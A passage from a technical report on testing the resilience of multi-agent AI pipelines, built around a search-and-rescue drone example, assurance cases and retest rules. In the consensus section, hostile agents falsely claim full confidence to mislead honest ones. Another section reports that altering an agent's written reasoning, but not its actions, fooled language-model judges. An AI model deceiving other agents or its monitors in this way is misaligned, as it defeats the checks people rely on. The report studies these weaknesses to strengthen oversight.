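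Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, applied the same formula to real upgrades in teams of two language models, a planner and an executor that carries out the plan. On questions about financial documents, a larger planner lowered accuracy from 28.7 to 20.0 per cent with a small executor, and from 60.0 to 57.3 per cent with a large one. On average, upgrading the planner lowered accuracy by 5.7 points, while upgrading the executor raised it by 34.3. On a medical test, by contrast, the planner upgrade added 29.0 points and the executor upgrade 3.0. The weak point may therefore depend on the kind of task.

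### Why a better model can make the system worse

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that improving one model can harm the models that use its output, even after those models are retrained. The improvement may discard information that a later model needs. For example, a model that gets better at telling cats from dogs may come to represent all dogs alike, so a later model can't use its output to identify breeds. The later model may also be too simple to use the better output, or have too little training data to learn how. When two models feed a third, improving one may make its output duplicate the other's, leaving the third with only one source of information.

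Upgrading one model at a time can miss the best combination. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step task in which one model finds a question in a table and another answers it. With GPT-4o mini in both steps, replacing either model alone brought no improvement. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find the question and Gemini 1.5 Pro to answer it scored 100 per cent, while the best single model used in both steps scored 30 per cent.

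In the search method of Chen and colleagues, another language model judges each step separately, which can reveal a good replacement before the final result improves. The search found the best pair after trying 10 of the 25 combinations. The researchers report gains of 5 to 70 points over the best single model, but the two largest gains came from artificial tasks. On four established benchmarks, the gains were 5 to 11 points. The models they tested are also now old.

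Jiang and colleagues found similar effects with newer models. On software repair, GPT-5.4 as planner with MiniMax-M2.7 as executor scored 44 points higher than single-model teams would at the same cost. With the roles reversed, the pair scored 8.1 points lower. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026) extends the search to prompts, choosing a prompt and a model for every role together.

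### Matching the remedy to the fault

Each remedy protects against some faults and does nothing about others:

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Use in the drone | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface check | Missing, late or malformed data | Planner rejects old terrain labels | Wrong data in the right format |
| Independent evidence path | Lost or damaged data | Thermal camera with its own link | A fault that reaches both paths |
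| Reviewer | Wrong content | Second model checks each drop site | A mistake that the reviewer shares |
| Fallback model | A failed model | Spare detector | A cause that both models share |
| Isolation | One part using up shared resources | Reserved memory for each model | Errors carried in messages |
| Circuit breaker | Repeated failures that spread | Planner stops using a failing classifier | Wrong outputs that raise no error |
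| Human takeover | Situations the software cannot handle | Operator steers | Too little time, or too many drones at once |

A circuit breaker is software that stops sending requests to a failing part and returns a planned substitute answer. The incident catalogue from Paul and Nandy includes tests of this and four other remedies. They injected 23 faults, one for each failure mode in the catalogue, into a system with six components, and ran 100 trials per fault with and without each remedy:

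| Remedy | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Failures reached 0.4 components on average instead of 3.8 | Under 2 milliseconds, and substitute answers for 30 seconds after a trip |
| Isolation | Failures affected 28% of simultaneous requests instead of 78% | 18% more peak memory |
| Quality checks between components | Caught 73% of silent failures | 120 milliseconds per request |
| Checks of an output's meaning | Caught 81% of errors that passed format checks | 80 to 150 milliseconds |
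| Strict data formats at interfaces | 92% fewer integration failures | 5 to 15 milliseconds per interface |

With three or more remedies in place, average recovery time fell from 28.7 to 8.4 minutes. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the baseline was weak, because it had only basic monitoring and no automatic retries. The faults also came from the catalogue that the remedies were designed to address, and Paul and Nandy give no false-alarm rate for the checks. A check that catches most bad answers may still not be worth using if it blocks many good ones.

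Strict formats can also make a system less accurate. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, Prajapati and Mohite (2026) ran a team of five agents on a small language model. The team solved 45 per cent of a set of arithmetic problems when the agents exchanged messages in JSON, a structured data format, and 82 per cent when they used plain text.

### Resending a message or checking its evidence

Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection in 1,098 runs. One resends lost requests and ignores duplicates. The other checks whether a message contains the required evidence and, if not, fetches it again from the source. Resending and ignoring duplicates fixed 67.9 per cent of the 106 failures that occurred without protection, and checking evidence fixed the other 32.1 per cent, with no overlap. The split reflects the mix of faults the researchers chose, so it does not show which protection a given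 system needs more.

The first kind raised success from 0 to 100 per cent when messages were lost or duplicated, but helped little when evidence was damaged. The second raised success from 55.6 to 100 per cent when messages were incomplete. Fetching evidence only after a failed check, rather than every time, also avoided two web requests per normal run, or 13 to 15 per cent of the total.

Protection worked only while at least one source remained unaffected by the fault. All 18 protected runs of the sequential team succeeded when the fault affected only the original message, but none did when it also affected the replacement message. The flat team's second route kept it working in that case, but not when the fault reached every route.

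### Reviewers can help or harm

Huang and colleagues tested two remedies for faulty agents. The Challenger is an added instruction that tells every agent to question the messages it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads and corrects every message. The table shows the percentage of programming problems that a linear team solved:

| Remedy | No fault | Agent with a faulty role | Altered messages |
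|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

Together, the remedies recovered 96 per cent of the loss from a faulty role and 93 per cent of the loss from altered messages. The Inspector adds work to every message, whereas the Challenger adds little. Huang and colleagues did not test a faulty Inspector.

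A reviewer can also make good work worse. When Prajapati and Mohite had their model revise its own programs, its success rate fell from 96.3 to 66.5 per cent. With a redesigned procedure that restricted the revision step, the rate was 95.1 per cent. The original procedure had raised the same model's arithmetic score from 75.0 to 86.2 per cent, so a reviewer that helps with one task may need testing again on another.

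The reviewer's ability matters too. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, a system with GPT-5.4 as planner and MiniMax-M2.7 as executor succeeded in 80.4 per cent of tool-use tasks. When GLM-5.1, a weaker planner, reviewed GPT-5.4's plans, success fell to 75.3 per cent. When the two swapped roles, it rose to 83.8 per cent, at 3.9 cents per task instead of 5.0. *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend* (2026) reports a similar result for programming. On its harder tasks, a pipeline with a cheap model as planner and final reviewer solved 10.6 percentage points fewer than one with a strong model throughout. A single call to the strong model did at least as well as any pipeline and cost less.

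Reviewers may find more errors if they work independently before they see the answer. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) cites a study of software tests written by language models. Tests written alongside the program found 25 per cent of its faults, while tests written after reading it found 14 per cent.

A model that explains failures well may still be poor at preventing them. Canale and Soulis also had five models supervise runs step by step, without knowing which would fail, and decide whether to intervene before each irreversible action, about 17 times per run. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished runs but was the weakest live supervisor, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs. A team should therefore test a reviewer, human or AI, in live conditions. The Tempe crash and the San Francisco power cut show why a test of human takeover must also include short warnings and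 many simultaneous requests.

### Consensus among faulty agents

Some teams have no trusted reviewer, and any agent may be wrong or hostile. Engineers call an agent Byzantine if it may behave in any way. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each agent score its neighbours' answers itself, discard a fixed number of the worst, and revise its own answer using the rest. The network must have enough links that discarding answers does not split the agents into isolated groups.

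In one test, four honest agents using GPT-5.6-sol and three hostile ones answered problems from a mathematics competition. The honest agents were right every time before the discussion and 93 per cent of the time after it. With an earlier method, which relies on each agent's stated confidence, they were right only 10 per cent of the time after the discussion, because the hostile agents always claimed full confidence.

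The new method is clearly better than the old one, but a simpler baseline would have beaten both. Four of the seven agents started with the right answer to every problem, so a majority vote without discussion would have scored 100 per cent, using 7 model calls per problem instead of 91. Discussion was more useful when the honest agents were weaker. On 500 mathematics problems with smaller models, the weaker honest agents improved from about 43 per cent to between 55 and 60 per cent, and the stronger ones from 68 to about 71 per cent. Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of hostile behaviour, and an attacker who writes persuasive wrong answers could do more damage.

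### Testing the repaired system

Suppose the drone's makers add a thermal camera and a rule that rejects old terrain labels. The retest should begin with undisturbed missions, because the new rule might reject usable labels and leave the drone with no drop site to propose. The team should compare the old and new versions on the same missions and record the added weight, delay and battery use.

The team then repeats the failed missions with and without the remedy. Both are necessary because some failures were partly bad luck and would not happen again even without the remedy. Canale and Soulis screened for this by repeating each run from an early step without changing anything. Of 143 runs, 40 gave results too unstable to use.

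The team designed the remedy around the old failures, so retesting on them cannot show whether it works more widely. The retest therefore needs disruptions that played no part in the design, such as smoke, snow or a failed radio link, and someone outside the design team should choose them.

Finally, the team makes the remedy itself fail. It can freeze the thermal camera, give the label check a wrong clock, or have the operator approve every proposal without looking. It should also test a single fault that affects both the original part and its backup, for example by cutting power to both cameras. The remedy has failed safely if the drone then stops proposing drops and shows the operator the reason. If the drone carries on as though both cameras were working, the team has added a new silent failure.

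## Judging the evidence and knowing when it expires

Someone now has to decide whether the drone may fly real missions, and that person usually works outside the test team. An assurance case gives them something definite to accept or reject. It consists of claims about the system, the evidence for them and the argument that links the two. Tests cover one version of a system, at sampled points and under chosen conditions, so the argument has to explain why the results should also hold in service. Richard and colleagues point out that without that argument, claims and evidence create only the appearance of assurance.

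Kapusta and colleagues, some of whom work in the US defence department's AI office, start from the broad claim that, within its scope, the system will do its job without unacceptable risk throughout its life. No test can support that claim directly, so in their framework developers divide it into smaller claims and agree beforehand how reviewers will judge each one.

### A short case for the drone

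Suppose the drone's makers have added the thermal camera and the check on old terrain labels. They claim that this version meets all four limits in daylight, over snow-free ground, with visibility of at least 60 metres and one trained operator for every two drones. The limits on area searched and breaks apply to each mission, but no test can show that every future mission will meet them. The claim is therefore that at least 95 missions in 100 will meet both. The evidence, with illustrative numbers, is as follows:

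| Subject | Result | What it supports, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Area searched and longest break | 6 failures in 300 simulated missions | Failure rate of 0.7 to 4.3% |
| Missed people | 8 misses in 2,000 simulated passes, one per mission | Miss rate of 0.2 to 0.8% |
| Unsafe drop sites | None in 2,995 simulated missions | Rate below 1 in 1,000 |
| Simulator | 40 field flights in clear air, all within margins set beforehand | No formal limit, but good agreement in clear air |

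The argument is that the rescue service will fly the version the team tested, and that the missions count as independent because each began after a full reset with new terrain and weather. The simulator's results matched the field flights, so they should carry over to real missions. This last inference doesn't cover fog, because the team has made no field flights in it.

A reviewer should also ask for the results in each condition. If 30 of the 300 missions had fog and all six failures happened in those, the drone failed in a fifth of its foggy missions. The reviewer could then accept the claim for clear air only. But narrowing the claim leaves fewer missions to support it. If a tenth of the 2,995 missions had fog, about 2,700 clear ones remain, and a perfect record in those supports only a limit of 1.1 in 1,000. The team would need about 300 more clear missions without an unsafe proposal.

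Each known gap needs an owner and a restriction that applies until the gap closes:

| Known gap | Restriction | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| No field flights in fog | Trial flights only, with no drops, and ground crews search the area again | Head of testing |
| No tests over snow | No flights over snow | Chief pilot |
| Both cameras share a power supply | No drops after a power warning | Chief engineer |
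| One operator has never supervised more than two drones | Two drones per operator | Head of operations |

The owner must have the authority to enforce the restriction, and the case should give a date by which the gap will close or come up for review.

### A review of 240 testing practices

Richard and colleagues examined how much confidence in AI agents for military command established testing can justify. They screened 26 documents, mainly from US, UK and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They included a practice only if its description showed what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. They then worked out what must be true of a system for each practice to work. They also interviewed a dozen specialists found through personal contacts.

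The result was eight assumptions, all of which AI agents weaken. The review excludes classical machine learning and language models that answer once and retain nothing, so it does not cover fixed pipelines. The last column below applies the assumptions to the search drone:

| Assumption | How agents weaken it | Does it hold for the drone? |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can divide the system's behaviour into classes and sample them | Agents devise new actions as they run | Mostly, since the planner only chooses routes and drop sites |
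| Testers can specify the inputs | Agents choose their own sources | Partly, since the sensors are fixed but the scenes are not |
| The set of connections is fixed | New tools and agents can join | Yes, until someone changes the wiring |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Small differences build up from step to step | Yes, after a full reset |
| Evidence stays valid until a declared change | Memory alters behaviour without one | No, if seasons change or the drone keeps its records |
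| The objective is fixed | Agents reorder their priorities | Yes |
| A part's tested behaviour is a good guide to its behaviour in the system | Agents act on one another's improvised messages | No |
| A person can supervise the system | There is more to check and less time | Only with few drones per operator |

One of the paper's military scenarios shows how sampling by class can fail. An agent proposes to move a maintenance unit, and also to move the unit that protects the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who classes both proposals as "reassign a unit" and samples only one may never examine the dangerous one.

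Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support broad claims about how such systems behave, but could support narrower ones as methods mature. For example, a team might show that an agent is fit for one role in stated conditions, that run-to-run variance stays within a measured range, that testers can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks right, or that software checks dangerous actions before they happen.

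Even these claims depend on immature methods. Testers often use a language model to judge an agent's recorded steps, but Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised such judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent. They inferred the eight weaknesses from descriptions of methods and systems, not from tests. Classified programmes may also have better methods. The review is therefore good evidence that published methods leave a gap, but weaker evidence of how often that gap leads to a wrong decision.

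Evidence about the drone can support stronger claims than evidence about an agent with memory, because the drone's missions are independent after a reset. But fixed pipelines have the same difficulty with component tests, and their surroundings also change, even when the models do not. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) lists dirty sensors, slowly changing landscapes and updates to sensor software as causes of gradual decline. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that in medicine, a new X-ray machine can change the images a model receives.

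### A graded rule for retesting

Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever someone identifies a potential risk nobody had anticipated. Repeating every test after every change would be wasteful, so a team can use three levels of reassessment. A quick check compares the old and new versions on recorded inputs and a few undisturbed missions. A partial retest repeats the whole-system tests for every limit and disruption that the dependency map links to the change. A full reassessment starts again from the map, and the team suspends the claim until the reassessment is complete.

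| What changed | Example | Minimum response |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Retrained detector | Partial retest |
| Prompt | Reworded instructions to an agent | Quick check for wording, partial retest for new duties |
| Tool | New weather service | Partial retest |
| Memory | Terrain map kept from last season | Quick check with the old and new contents |
| Topology | Detector now reports directly to the operator | Full reassessment |
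| Supplier | Provider replaces a model behind the same interface | Partial retest |
| Operating condition | First winter with snow | Full reassessment for that condition |
| User practice | One operator now supervises five drones | Partial retest with real operators |

If a quick check finds a difference larger than the normal variation between runs, the team does a partial retest. If the partial retest finds that a limit has been broken or a link is missing from the map, the team does a full reassessment. The team should always compare the current version with the last fully assessed one. Otherwise, ten small changes could each pass a quick check but together make the drone much worse.

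The old detector's perfect record on drop sites does not carry over to a retrained one. The team has to rerun the 2,995 missions unless the map shows that the changed part cannot affect the choice of site. Some changes can be approved in advance. Richard and colleagues point to US medical regulators, whose change control plans let a manufacturer make a limited range of pre-authorised modifications.

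A supplier's changes are harder to catch because the supplier may replace a model without notice. *The AI Resilience Gap* recommends checking outputs against a fixed set of test cases. A team that runs the same cases every day may notice a change before its users do.

### When unchanged software behaves differently

A program's output depends on its current input and on anything it has stored:

output = f(input, memory)

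Version control tracks the software, f, but not the system's memory. Suppose the drone keeps its record of finished strips between missions, and the planner once marked a strip as finished by mistake. Forty missions later, the same software in the same weather skips that strip, although it searched it in every test that began with an empty record. The version number has not changed, so nothing prompts a retest.

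Clearing the memory before each mission solves the problem for the drone, but not for an agent that needs its memory to do its job. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen twin, a copy of the system with the model, settings and memory it had when it was approved. The team regularly gives the twin a sample of live inputs and compares its decisions with those of the system in service. A difference may mean that the system has learned something useful or gone wrong, so a person still has to judge which. For the drone, the comparison is valid only until the two choose different routes, because the recorded images then no longer match the twin's position.

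To find out whether memory caused a change, testers can vary its contents while keeping everything else the same, and include runs with no memory. Deleting a faulty entry may not fix the problem, because an agent may already have copied the error into a summary or passed it to another agent. The agent's log should therefore also show which later steps used each entry.

### What to measure in service

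A service can respond on time and still give wrong answers. *The AI Resilience Gap* gives the example of a bank that uses a model to score loan applications and is expanding to a new group of customers. The model still answers every request on time, but its scores become less and less accurate for the new customers. The paper proposes limiting incorrect answers as well as outages, and deciding in advance how wrong the answers may become before the service counts as failed.

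For the drone, measuring correctness means that ground crews must search a random sample of finished strips again, since nobody would otherwise learn about most of the people it missed. The triggers below are illustrations:

| Field measurement | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Area searched and longest break, from the flight path | 6 failed missions in a batch of 50 | Full reassessment |
| People in strips that crews search again | Drone missed 2 of 30 | Full reassessment |
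| Unsafe drop proposals | 1 | Stop drops and investigate |
| Unsafe drop proposals | 2 in a batch of 100 missions | Withdraw the claim |
| Age of terrain labels when the drone arrives | Older than in any test | Partial retest |
| Weather and ground | Outside the claim's scope | End the mission |
| Operator's response to a planted unsafe site in an exercise | Approval | Retrain and retest with operators |

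If a drone were exactly at its limits, each of the triggers based on 50 missions, 30 people or 100 missions would go off by chance in fewer than 5 per cent of batches. A single unsafe proposal is weaker evidence, because about 10 per cent of batches of 100 from such a drone would contain at least one. Stopping drops is still sensible, since a bad drop could do serious harm and the search can continue without them.

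The exercise with a planted site is necessary because approval rates, as Richard and colleagues observe, rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes a habit. The team should also keep the original test results as a fixed baseline, because monitoring software that keeps updating its definition of "normal" can miss a slow decline. How much change should trigger a retest is still an open research question, so the mission owner has to choose the thresholds and justify them.

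### What current rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems (European Commission, *Article 15*). Makers may use redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. The article sets no pass mark and prescribes no test. It only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Its clause on feedback loops applies to systems that continue to learn in service, so it doesn't cover the loop through the drone's route.

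These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment. For AI in products covered by Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* confirms both dates. The delay was partly because technical standards were late.

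A high-risk system already on the market by its starting date under the Act generally comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. A record of every model change is therefore useful legally as well as technically. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. By 2 September 2027, the Commission must publish guidance on monitoring systems in service. Civil aviation is regulated separately, and the Commission takes the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, so Article 15 would probably affect a civil search drone only indirectly.

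The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. All but the smallest must test the systems that support their critical or important functions at least once a year. DORA's list of suitable tests includes performance, scenario-based and end-to-end testing, but no specific test of whether a model's answers are right. In November 2025 someone asked the European supervisors what "end-to-end" means here. EIOPA, the insurance supervisor, lists the question as rejected in *3467* (2025). Significant firms must also undergo penetration tests modelled on real threats, according to the *DORA* page of the FMA, Austria's financial regulator.

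A technical standard under DORA, reproduced by Springlex (2024), is more useful to an assessor. It requires firms to test their continuity plans against severe but plausible scenarios, include outside suppliers where relevant and challenge the plans' assumptions. Larger firms must also practise switching to their backups. An assessor can apply these requirements to a failed model, but the firm still has to decide what counts as a wrong answer.

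US defence guidance likewise specifies test procedures more than pass marks. Directive 3000.09, in the January 2023 version quoted by the National Academies, provides for an evaluation of whether autonomous weapons have met standards for rigorous testing "in realistic operational conditions", including possible enemy action. The framework from Kapusta and colleagues covers AI systems more broadly, but it is a proposal and lets each programme decide what levels of performance and risk are acceptable. In June 2026 the defence department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will present options to commanders. Richard and colleagues treat this as a commitment that still needs evidence. FAIREST provides a way to plan such tests, but it doesn't set thresholds either.

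### Serious defects and their signs

Any of these defects is reason to return an assessment to its authors:

| Defect | Sign |
|---|---|
| The claim has no boundary | "Resilient" appears without conditions, versions or a time window |
| The team set the limits after seeing the results | The limits have no date, or one later than the first run |
| The evidence concerns another version | Version numbers in the test log and the delivered system differ |
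| Nobody tested the whole system | Every result is an accuracy score for one model |
| The calculation assumes independent errors | The team multiplied error rates but never counted joint failures |
| Faults may not have reached their targets | The log lists injection commands but no confirmed deliveries |
| The system grades itself | The area searched comes from the planner's own record |
| The sample is smaller than it looks | The report counts frames or messages instead of missions |
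| Failed runs are missing | The numbers of planned and reported runs differ without explanation |
| The simulator is unchecked where it matters | There are results for fog but no field flights in fog |
| A backup shares the original's weakness | Both use one power supply, or the supplier cannot name the base model |
| A fallback exists only on paper | Nobody can give the date of the last exercise or name the staff on duty |
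| Silent failures would go unnoticed | Every alarm concerns an outage, a delay or an error message |
| The remedy fits only the old failures | The retest contains no new disruption |
| The evidence never expires | The case has no review date, retest triggers or owners for its gaps |
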